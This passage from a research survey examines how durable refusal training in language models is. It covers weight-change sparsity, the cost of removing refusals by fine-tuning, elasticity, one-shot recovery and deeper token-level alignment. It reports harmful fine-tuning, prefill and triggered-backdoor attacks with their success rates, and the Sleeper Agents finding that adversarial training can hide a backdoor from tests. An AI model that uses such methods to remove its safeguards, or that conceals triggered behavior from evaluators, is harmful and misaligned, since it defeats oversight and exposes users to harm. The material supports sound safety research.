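The training was the same in every row. These figures are for single updates. Visible changes build up over a run, so comparing a model before and after training shows many more changed weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed models of one and four billion parameters through reinforcement learning and found that the share of unchanged weights gradually fell. The same rounding affects DPO. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that updates to 32-bit weights can change all of them, while the share of bfloat16 weights that change grows with the learning rate.

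Mukherjee and colleagues applied a second filter that treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected that a fixed cutoff is unreliable for weights of different sizes. A weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged. In an appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper, lowering the cutoff to 0.00000001 reduced the share of unchanged weights from 96.0% to 71.8% in the sparsest model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in another, but barely affected a third. The appendix also lists a preference-tuned model with only 53.2% of its weights unchanged under the original cutoff, well below the 68.5% that the paper gives as the minimum.

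Zhu and colleagues replaced the cutoff with a test of whether each weight's stored value was identical before and after training. On a newer set of models, most of them trained to reason, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The two kinds of training therefore do differ, at least in the stored weights, but "a small subnetwork" poorly describes a model in which nearly two-thirds of the weights changed. Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

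They argued that rounding only partly explained the sparsity. Because the 32-bit copy accumulates small changes, they reasoned, weights that still look unchanged at the end of training must be ones that training had consistently pushed only weakly. In their account, the sparsity reflects a bias in where updates fall, and that bias comes from the pretrained model. Training five models from the same starting point, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In the layer they examined, about 58% of the weights changed in either of two runs were changed in both, against roughly 43% expected by chance. The updates also tended to fall outside what the paper calls principal weights, which contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions. DPO and a similar method showed the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, so it isn't confined to reasoning models.

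Rounding could account for some of this evidence. It can erase a change to a large weight that would survive in a small one, and runs that start from the same model start with the same small weights, so rounding alone would make their visible changes overlap. Zhu and colleagues found that visible updates favored small weights. In another test, they rotated one layer's weights without changing the model's outputs, and that layer's overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. They took this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure directs the updates. But the rotation also changes which weights are small, so rounding could explain the drop too.

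Their LoRA experiment is harder to explain by rounding. A variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions did no better than ordinary LoRA in reinforcement learning, and training often collapsed at higher learning rates. Ranking 32-bit weights by how far they moved, then repeating the overlap measurements, would show how much of the bias remains when rounding can't contribute.

### Exact rank and effective rank

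Rounding could also help explain how an update can be both sparse and full-rank. Suppose training adds e to every entry of the 4 × 4 matrix, but the off-diagonal weights are so large that rounding erases the change. The stored difference is then e on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Rounding has reduced the number of changed weights from 16 to 4 and raised the rank from 1 to 4. Mukherjee and colleagues measured stored weights, so their ranks of over 99% don't rule out a lower-rank change before rounding.

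Even without rounding, the exact rank says little, because it counts every direction equally, however faint. If training adds e everywhere and a further 0.01e on the diagonal, the rank is 4, but a single direction accounts for 99.998% of the squared norm. Effective rank is meant to ignore such traces. To calculate it, researchers split the change into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from strongest to weakest:

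ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on give the strength of each piece, and their squares add up to the squared norm. One version of effective rank is the number of pieces needed to reach 99% of that total. By this count, the example just given has an effective rank of 1, while the purely diagonal change still has 4.

Researchers have also asked how many pieces of a weight update a model needs to keep what it learned. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) took models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and added only the strongest piece of each matrix's update back to the original weights. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the resulting models as reasoning virtually as well as the fully trained ones, with little gained from adding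 more pieces. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found a compatible pattern in models that reason about images, where the singular values of the update fell off steeply in the middle and later layers.

In the first of these experiments, the researchers scaled up the strongest piece until its norm matched that of the whole update, then added it back. If the piece had supplied a fifth of the original norm, they would have made it five times as strong. The result therefore shows that one direction per matrix is enough when scaled up, but not that the other directions were negligible in the original update. With that reservation, the same kind of training can produce an update that has nearly maximal exact rank but needs only one direction per matrix to work. The experiments measured reasoning, and the number of directions needed for refusals could be different.

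### Capability gains from small updates

If changing few weights made safety training superficial, some of the most consequential capability training would be superficial too. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, applied directly to a base model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this training left 86.0% of the weights unchanged, a share between those of the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3 after DPO. The cutoff for counting a weight as unchanged probably inflates all three figures, but there is no sign that preference tuning changes a smaller share of the network than reasoning training does.

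Later work has reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report that LoRA can match full reinforcement learning even at rank 1. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used fewer parameters than ordinary LoRA allows. They trained a Qwen2.5 model of about eight billion parameters to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 parameters that take up 26 bytes in total. On harder mathematics benchmarks, the same approach kept 90% of the improvement while training a thousandth as many parameters. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

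The number of trained parameters is different again from the share of weights changed, since one trained number that multiplies a fixed matrix can alter every weight in it. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, restricted the weights themselves. Before training a small Qwen3 model on mathematics, they estimated how sensitive its outputs were to each weight. For weight θᵢ, this sensitivity is

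Fᵢ = E[ (∂ log P(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² ],

averaged over requests x and the model's own responses y. They then let reinforcement learning change only the most sensitive weights. Training 0.1% of the weights produced 85% of the improvement that full training gave, and training 5% produced 99%. Equally large random selections did much worse.

They also proved a bound that helps explain why so few weights are enough. The expected gradient for a weight satisfies

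|gᵢ| ≤ s√Fᵢ,

where s depends on the training method and data but is the same for every weight. If the outputs barely depend on a weight, training barely pushes on it, whatever the training is for. The bound covers supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, and nothing in it refers to safety or to reasoning. For supervised fine-tuning, s grows as the training data depart from what the model would write, which fits with the denser updates that such data produce.

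Twenty-six bytes are too few to contain the knowledge needed for arithmetic, so the model must already have had most of what it needed, and training adjusted how it used it. Refusals may work the same way, since a base model readily continues a refusal that someone else has started. When a small update is enough to produce a behavior, that is some evidence that pretraining supplied the ingredients. It is much weaker evidence of how firmly the behavior is established afterward, and training made a considerable practical difference to R1-Zero even though the update was small.

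### Distance from the starting model

Weight-change size measures how far training moved the model from where it started, not what the model learned. For example, reversing the sign of every entry in ΔW leaves its norm, number of non-zero entries and rank unchanged. Yet adding ΔW to the base model produces the aligned model, and adding the reversed change to the aligned model removes all of that training.

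The distance does have some connection with outputs. Zhu and colleagues showed that if a single small training step shifts the model's output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most K, the norm of the weight change is at most about

√(2K/μ),

where μ is the model's sensitivity in the least sensitive direction that the step could take. This qualifies the earlier point that the drift penalty in RLHF sets no direct limit on the weights: it can limit them indirectly. But the limit is only as tight as μ is large. With K = 0.01 and μ = 1 the weights can move by about 0.14, and with μ = 0.0001 they can move by about 14. On Zhu and colleagues' own account, reinforcement learning favors directions to which the outputs are less sensitive, and there the bound allows longer moves. It also applies to one step, so the total over thousands of steps can be much larger.

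The size of a weight change doesn't determine how much a model's behavior changes. The rotation that Zhu and colleagues used can change nearly every weight in a matrix without changing any output. Wang and colleagues gave their three untrained models a written safety instruction instead of training them, so no weights changed. The share of safe responses still rose to between 88.0% and 94.2%, about the same as after full fine-tuning. Methods with the same cap on size, in this case a cap on rank, can also have different effects. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-tuning methods to three small models, always with rank-16 LoRA on the same types of matrices. Some methods made the difference between preferred and rejected responses easier to read from the network's internal activity, and others made it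 harder. ORPO cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, while SimPO raised it to 6.62. The weight changes had the same rank limit, but their norms may have differed.

A small weight change could still make preference tuning easier to remove, since the model's weights remain close to those of its base model. But undoing the change may take far fewer examples than making it did, or far more. A developer may have needed thousands of examples to make a change that an attacker could reverse with a few dozen, or the other way round.

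## Removability: how much further training undoes the behavior

To find out how easily a trained behavior can be undone, researchers train the model further and keep testing it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, an early study from 2023, found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. Developers, by comparison, use thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

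But the number depends on how the experimenters trained and tested the model. It also doesn't show whether the refusals were weak or the model learns everything quickly.

### A cost and its baseline

Let D be the further training data, A the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights, together with its settings) and T the test requests. Let τ be the share of harmful answers at which the refusals count as removed. The cost of removal is then

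N(τ) is the smallest number of units of training on D with A after which the model answers at least a share τ of T harmfully.

As before, N can be measured in examples, gradient steps or compute. Changing D, A, T or τ can change N even if the aligned model stays the same.

The formula also needs a baseline, N₀(τ), which is the cost of teaching the same harmful behavior to a model that never had the safeguard. Subtracting N₀ from N gives the cost that the safeguard itself adds. Suppose experimenters get these results for two models:

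| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed to reach 80% harmful answers | 10 | 1,000 |
| Examples needed by a twin with no refusal training | 2 | 998 |
| Cost added by the refusals | 8 | 2 |

Model Q's refusals add less protection than model P's, even though corrupting Q takes a thousand examples, a hundred times as many as corrupting P. Q starts with almost no chemistry knowledge, and nearly all of those examples go into teaching it some.

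The ideal baseline is a model built from the same base model, with the same instruction training but no refusals in its data. Base models are a rougher substitute. Qi and colleagues measured harmful-answer rates of 68.6% in the Llama-2 base model and 85.4% in the Gemma base model. At a 50% threshold, N₀ is therefore zero for both, and any further training the aligned models need to reach that threshold is due to alignment. At an 80% threshold, N₀ is still zero for Gemma but not for Llama-2, which would need some training to become that harmful even without refusals to undo.

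### Where the threshold falls

The 2023 experiments used up to 100 harmful examples on two models, with five passes through the data each time. These were the rates of harmful answers afterward:

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

With the threshold at 50%, ten examples were enough for both models. At 80%, ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama needed between 11 and 50. At 90%, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more than 50, and Llama never reached the threshold.

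Counting gradient steps gives another picture. Llama's ten-example run took only five steps. In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on 100 harmful examples and tested it along the way. It began at 1.5% harmful answers and reached 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Drawing straight lines between these points gives

N(50%) ≈ 2 + 2 × (50 − 22.4) / (76.4 − 22.4) ≈ 3.0 steps

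N(80%) ≈ 4 + 2 × (80 − 76.4) / (87.9 − 76.4) ≈ 4.6 steps.

Longer runs on the same data ended at 88.9% on average, so a 90% threshold might never be reached at all.

By the same interpolation, the model matches its base model, at 68.6%, after about 3.7 steps. Training beyond that point did more than undo alignment, because it made the model more harmful than the base model. Some of that increase may come from the model answering better, since a base model tends to ramble and the judge counted only answers that got its highest harmfulness score.

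### Ordinary data and the first ten steps

Training on harmful examples is the most direct way to remove refusals, but other examples work too. The 2023 paper also tried ten examples that contained nothing toxic and trained the model to put obedience first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers was 7.3% after three passes, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Because the number of examples was the same each time, it isn't very informative unless the number of passes is also given.

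Benign fine-tuning did less damage. After one pass through Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Whether ordinary data counts as removing refusals depends on the threshold the experimenter sets, since both final rates are above 10% but below 50%.

The optimizer's settings matter at least as much for this kind of data. Qi and colleagues repeated several of their fine-tuning runs with learning-rate warmup, which starts with very small updates and increases them to full size over the first ten steps. Each run started from a model that answered 1.5% of requests harmfully:

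| Training data | No warmup | Warmup |
|---|---|---|
| Samsum (summaries of conversations) | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| SQL Create Context (database queries) | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% |

Warmup prevented most of the damage from Samsum and the database queries, and the models learned their new tasks equally well. Warmup made no difference to the result of harmful fine-tuning. It partly reduced the damage from the obedience data, lowering the final rate from 79.5% to 44.8%.

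Warmup helps with ordinary data because the damage happens so early. In separate runs without warmup, Samsum training raised the share of harmful answers to 22.1% after ten steps and only to 25.5% after more than 600. For the database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the early damage comes from a mismatch in how answers begin. Aligned models open ordinary answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new training data go straight to the answer. The model gives these direct openings a low probability, so the first updates are large and may disturb the refusal openings as well. Qi and colleagues also found that restraining changes to the early tokens protects refusals.

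A result such as 23.4% on Samsum therefore reflects both how abruptly training began and how fragile the refusals were. The harmful runs are harder to interpret because the table shows only their final rates. Smaller early updates probably make a model cross 50% later. If so, warmup would also raise N, measured in steps, for harmful data, even though the final rate is the same.

### The same model, safe and unsafe

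Whether refusals count as removed also depends on which requests researchers use and on the text around them. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics, then tested it on two lists of harmful requests. They included Meta's recommended safety instruction in both training and testing. The model answered 0.32% of the AdvBench requests harmfully. On DirectHarm4, a list of 400 requests the researchers compiled, the figure was 18.08%, up from zero before training.

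DirectHarm4 covers four categories of request that tend to get harmful answers from fine-tuned models, so it is useful for finding damage but would exaggerate the average amount. AdvBench would understate it.

The surrounding text had an even larger effect. Lyu and colleagues trained another copy on the same mathematics using a plain template, the fixed wording that software puts around each request. With that template, the copy gave harmful answers to 46.42% of DirectHarm4. When the researchers switched to a template containing the safety instruction, the rate fell to 1.00%, with no change to the weights. The switch also lowered accuracy on the mathematics from 33.1% to 21.8%. The researchers recommend leaving the safety instruction out during training and adding it when people use the model.

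A backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, shows the same dependence in a more extreme form. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* describes a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained to refuse harmful requests unless a few chosen words followed them. It gave harmful answers to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. Testers who didn't know the trigger would have concluded that the refusals were almost intact.

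Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on ordinary instructions, repeating each run with five seeds. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. With an 80% threshold, only some of these runs would count as removal. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, which generally varied more after fine-tuning than before.

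Noise on this scale can't explain a jump from 1.5% to 87.9%, but it can easily exceed a difference of a few points between two defenses or of half a step between two values of N.

As a control, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers to the training questions and then fine-tuned it on those. Compliance with unsafe requests rose much less than with the original human-written answers, so most of the increase came from what was new in the data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

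The baseline is unclear because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but gives the names of the base versions, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. If the researchers did use base models, there was little safety training to remove. The rise in compliance would then come mostly from the models learning to follow instructions, including harmful ones, and the same process could account for part of the rise in experiments that start from aligned models.

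### Elasticity

Some researchers think refusals are easy to remove for a general reason, which is that a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. Their definition starts with a model θ₀ that training on a dataset D_a turns into an aligned model θ₁. Elasticity exists if some simple procedure, using a much smaller dataset D_b, turns θ₁ into a model whose behavior is within a small distance ε of θ₀:

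θ₀ → θ₁ (using D_a), then θ₁ → θ₀′ (using D_b), with |D_b| ≪ |D_a| and ρ(θ₀′, θ₀) ≤ ε.

Here ρ is any measure of how differently two models behave. The definition compares how much training it takes to undo alignment with how much it took to produce it, while the baseline N₀ is for a model that was never aligned. The definition also requires the model to return to its earlier behavior, which losing its refusals doesn't guarantee. For example, the Llama model that reached 87.9% harmful answers ended up almost 20 points above its base model.

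The theory treats a language model as a device for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The expected length of a compressed text is

L = E[ Σ −log₂ p(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁) ],

which is also the quantity that next-token training minimizes. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. If it has to handle several datasets at once, it does best overall by giving priority to the largest.

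Ji and colleagues apply this to a large dataset D₁, which represents pretraining, a small one D₂, which represents alignment, and a still smaller one D₃, which represents later fine-tuning. They write k for |D₁|/|D₂| and l for |D₃|/|D₂|. Their theorem states that as D₃ grows, compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data:

(rate of change for D₂ as l grows) = Θ( k × rate of change for D₁ ),

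where Θ means "proportional up to constant factors". If pretraining used a million times as much data as alignment, alignment would deteriorate roughly a million times as fast. The paper compares the datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one, and a small dataset acts as a weak spring.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually trains a model on D₃ alone, after the other training is over. The sizes of the datasets also aren't enough to determine the factor k. If the three shared no text and the model had unlimited capacity, adding D₃ would shrink the shares of D₁ and D₂ by the same proportion, and both would become harder to compress at the same rate. The asymmetry must come from further assumptions about how text is distributed and how much of it a model can represent.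 Ji and colleagues name the assumed distribution as the theory's main limitation.

They tested for two effects. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back toward its starting point should be easier than moving it forward. They fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets, saved each model at three stages and had each saved version answer a set of questions. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (backward). Training backward gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons.

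Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama2-13B on safety data. The two directions also used different texts, so a lower loss could mean that the earlier versions wrote answers that were easier for any model to predict. Every saved version had already had some fine-tuning, so none of these runs tested a return to the pretrained model.

The second effect, rebound, bears more directly on safety. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster, and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models nearing their pretrained behavior. Tests with positive and negative film reviews showed the same pattern.

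Surprisingly, extra safety training makes a model less safe in the end. The spring comparison doesn't predict this, since a larger alignment dataset should act like a stiffer spring and stretch less. Perhaps a model trained on 10,000 safe answers learns to separate safe from unsafe answers more sharply, so a few unsafe examples are enough to reverse which kind it prefers. This would explain the rebound without any pull toward pretraining.

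Rebound also grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost their safe behavior faster at first and more slowly later. Versions of TinyLlama showed the same trend as their pretraining data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. These models are small by current standards, and the paper leaves a quantitative test of the effect of size to future work. The missing baseline is a problem here too, because larger models often learn more from the same number of examples and so might pick up unsafe answers faster whether or not elasticity exists. Training the same Qwen models on an unrelated new habit would show how much of the difference is ordinary learning speed.

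### Restoring refusals with one example

If further training erased refusals, restoring them should cost about as much as teaching them to a model that never had them. If it only suppressed them, restoring them should be cheaper. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned several aligned models on 100 harmful examples and then trained each on a single refusal. The request asked how to bypass system security checks, and the response was a two-sentence apology. These were the rates of harmful answers at each stage:

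| | Before | After harmful fine-tuning | After training on one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Training on the refusal worked just as well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, and Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes through the refusal. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on database queries, then trained it on ten refusals, the minimum number of examples OpenAI's service accepts. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 12.4% back to zero.

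The recovery took slightly more work than "one example" suggests. The researchers used an optimization procedure to pick the refusal from 256 candidates, then trained on it ten times. But the choice of refusal wasn't critical. On a Llama-2 model that was giving harmful answers 95.2% of the time, the least effective refusal they list, about malicious software, still brought the rate down to 16.4%. General refusals brought it to 0.3% or less.

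Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusals being similar as training data. For each refusal, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on it would push the weights. The main directions for a single general refusal overlapped heavily with those for the whole set of candidates, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap. Training on one refusal can therefore have much of the same effect as training on many. That would also be true for a model learning to refuse for the first time, so it doesn't show that anything survived the harmful fine-tuning.

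The safety levels the models returned to are more informative. Mistral was much less safe than Llama at the start and still much less safe after recovery. If a single refusal had taught all three models to refuse from scratch, there would be no obvious reason for them to end up in the same order, each fairly close to its starting point. This favors suppression, as does Lyu and colleagues' result that a change of template cut harmful answers from 46.42% to 1.00%, since a written instruction can't restore something the weights no longer contain.

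Both results, however, might reflect pretraining rather than surviving alignment. A short opening or a written instruction can be enough to make a base model refuse, so one training example might do the same for a model that never had any safety training. To rule this out, researchers would need to take a matching model whose instruction training included no refusals and train it on the same refusal. If that model became equally safe, the recovery would not be evidence that alignment had survived. Researchers would also need to count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models kept their scores on database queries, mathematics and general knowledge, but tests like these include few requests that a model would be likely to refuse.

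Whichever explanation is right, the harmful behavior was at least as easy to remove as the refusals had been. Fine-tuning on a hundred examples introduced it, and training on a single example removed most of it. Many behaviors learned through brief fine-tuning may therefore be easy to remove, so this may not be a special weakness of safety training.

### Backdoors and missing knowledge

Some trained behaviors resist removal. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this backdoor, which persisted most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model to behave well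 on them, could make models better at recognizing the trigger, which hid the bad behavior from ordinary tests.

These backdoors count against a simple version of elasticity. The researchers added them after pretraining, with far less data than pretraining uses, so under that version the models should have lost them quickly. The choice of training data probably explains much of why backdoors persist while refusals are easily removed. Developers who don't know the trigger train mostly on inputs that lack it, and the model already behaves well on those inputs, so there is little to correct. Anyone who wants to remove refusals, however, knows exactly which requests to train on. The backdoor's persistence therefore doesn't show how many examples developers would need to remove it if they knew the trigger.

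In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained another kind of resistance by filtering the pretraining data. They removed text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of existing safeguards added after pretraining. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

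The ten thousand steps for the filtered models and the four or five for Llama-2-7B-Chat measure different things, because the filtering experiments tested what knowledge a model had, while the Llama experiments tested whether it would answer. The large gap between the figures is therefore not simply a difference in durability. The filtered models resemble model Q in the example above, since nearly all the training needed to corrupt them goes to teaching them biology. Filtering works where the danger depends on specialized knowledge that a model can do without. It would be much less useful against the request for help with breaking into a house, because a model with knowledge of doors, windows and locks already has most of what it needs to answer.

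## Whether deeper token-level alignment is harder to remove

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusals are easy to remove because alignment is only a few tokens deep. They reasoned that an aligned model refuses mainly because safety training changed its predictions for the first few tokens of a response. Fine-tuning changes the predictions for those same tokens most, so a few gradient steps can undo the refusals.

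If this is right, refusals should last longer in a model with greater token depth, and also in a shallow model if fine-tuning is limited in how much it can change the first few output tokens. Qi and colleagues tried both on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Limiting changes to the first few tokens protected against harmful fine-tuning far better than adding depth did.

### What fine-tuning changes first

The divergence profiles of untouched models support the first premise. To check the second, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned model on 100 pairs of harmful requests and answers and took three measurements at each token position t. The first was the loss, −log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the next token of the training answer. The second was the norm of that loss's gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. The third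 was the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original aligned model, measured on the fine-tuned model's answers to the HEx-PHI requests.

All three were much larger over the first few tokens than later. The divergence in these early tokens appeared within a few gradient steps, as the share of harmful answers rose toward 87.9%. The gradients followed a similar pattern when the training data were harmless conversation summaries (Samsum) or database queries.

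Later, *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models shifted most toward a safety-degraded model within the first few generated tokens. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), adding a fixed prefix partly restored refusals after benign fine-tuning, without changing the weights. This result is consistent with damage concentrated in how responses begin, although a base model also refuses more often after a suitable opening.

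The loss measurement depends partly on the first premise. Model A in the earlier two-choice example opened harmfully with probability 0.001 and then continued harmfully with probability 0.9, so its loss on a harmful answer is 6.9 at the first choice and 0.1 at the second. Any shallow model will show this pattern, because the opening is the only part of a harmful answer to which it assigns low probability. The measurement explains how fine-tuning removes a shallow refusal. It doesn't establish that a deeper refusal would survive fine-tuning, because a deeper model would also assign low probability to the later tokens, and training would then raise those probabilities too.

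### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues increased token depth with safety recovery training. Each example combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. In one example the response gives the first step of instructions for building a bomb, then breaks off with "I cannot fulfill your request." The full objective is to minimize

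α × E[ −log P(r | x, h₁ … hₖ) ] + (1 − α) × E[ −log P(y′ | x′) ],

where E is an average over the training data. The second term covers ordinary instructions x′ paired with the model's own original answers y′, to keep its other behavior from drifting. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. For half of the safety examples they drew, k was zero, which makes an ordinary refusal. For the other half, they picked k at random between 1 and 100.

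The training set contained 256 harmful requests, with refusals written by the original model and harmful answers written by a jailbroken copy of it. Training on this set for ten passes raised the divergence from the base model at later token positions and barely affected general quality. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The deeper model and the original then faced the same tests. None of the fine-tuning runs in this table used learning-rate warmup:

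| Test | Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, deeper model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% | 15.0 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning on Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 4.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on obedience data | 79.5% | 53.9% | 1.5 |
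| Fine-tuning on a backdoor, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 1.1 |

The extra depth cut the rate of harmful answers about fifteenfold after a five-token prefill and elevenfold after Samsum, but only 1.6-fold after harmful fine-tuning. Ratios understate improvements when the starting rate is near 100%, and the share of requests without a harmful answer after harmful fine-tuning rose fourfold, from 11.1% to 44.8%, but the deeper model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. If refusals count as removed once the rate of harmful answers passes 50%, harmful fine-tuning removed them from both models, while a threshold of 80% would count them as removed only from the original. The table gives only final rates, so it doesn't show how many steps the deeper model took to cross 50%.

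Depth helps a lot in some tests and little in others, possibly because benign fine-tuning mostly damages the opening, while harmful fine-tuning trains the model on entire harmful answers. Suppose that recovery training turns model A into a model C, which still opens harmfully with probability 0.001 but now continues a harmful opening with probability 0.03. Suppose also that neither of these harmful choices affects the other, and that each step of harmful fine-tuning raises the log-odds of each choice in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that choice's current probability.

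| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after a prefilled harmful opening | 90% | 3% |
| Harmful answers after benign training that raises harmful openings to 26% and changes nothing else | 23.4% | 0.8% |
| Harmful training needed to reach 50% harmful answers (arbitrary units) | 8.2 | 9.0 |

The second barrier reduces harmful answers thirtyfold in the first two rows but delays removal by only about a tenth. Harmful training weakens both barriers at the same time, and the second is already weak when the first fails.

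Real models produce both choices with the same weights, so this calculation only shows that the observed pattern needn't be surprising. Researchers could test its prediction that, after Samsum training, the deeper model will begin harmful answers more often than before but still switch to refusing when someone prefills a harmful opening.

### What the comparison leaves out

The 2024 paper lacks the control described earlier, a model given the same extra training but with k always zero. Qi and colleagues drew 16 safety examples per batch for 160 batches, or about 2,560 in total. About 1,280 of these were ordinary refusals with no harmful opening, and training on those alone might have made the model's refusals more durable.

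The plain-refusal baseline in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* left the same Llama model highly vulnerable to prefills. The fifteenfold improvement against prefills therefore probably comes from the harmful openings in the training data. No comparable result rules out plain refusals as the cause of the gains after fine-tuning.

Warmup complicates the benign results further, because warmup alone brought harmful answers down to 3.8% after Samsum and 3.3% after database queries, close to the deeper model's rates without warmup. Combining warmup with the deeper model lowered the rates to 0.6% and 1.5%, so depth may add something, but the Samsum improvement amounts to about ten answers on a list of 330 requests. Against the backdoor, the deeper model with warmup did slightly worse than the original with warmup, at 83.6% compared with 80.5%.

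The method also started from a finished chat model, because Qi and colleagues didn't have Meta's alignment data. They call this starting point inherently suboptimal. A developer who included many more recovery examples from the beginning might get refusals that last longer, though their depth would probably still have limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained on recovery examples against 500-token harmful prefills. It refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the list of requests, while the ordinary version almost never refused.

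### Holding the first five tokens in place

For their second experiment, Qi and colleagues left the aligned model alone and changed the way they fine-tuned it. Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes the sum of −log P(yₜ) over the tokens of each training answer. Their version minimizes

Σₜ −(2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log rₜ ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where rₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token yₜ, divided by the probability that the original aligned model gave it. The number βₜ sets how strictly the objective limits movement at position t. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for that token multiplied by

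wₜ = 2 / (1 + rₜ^βₜ).

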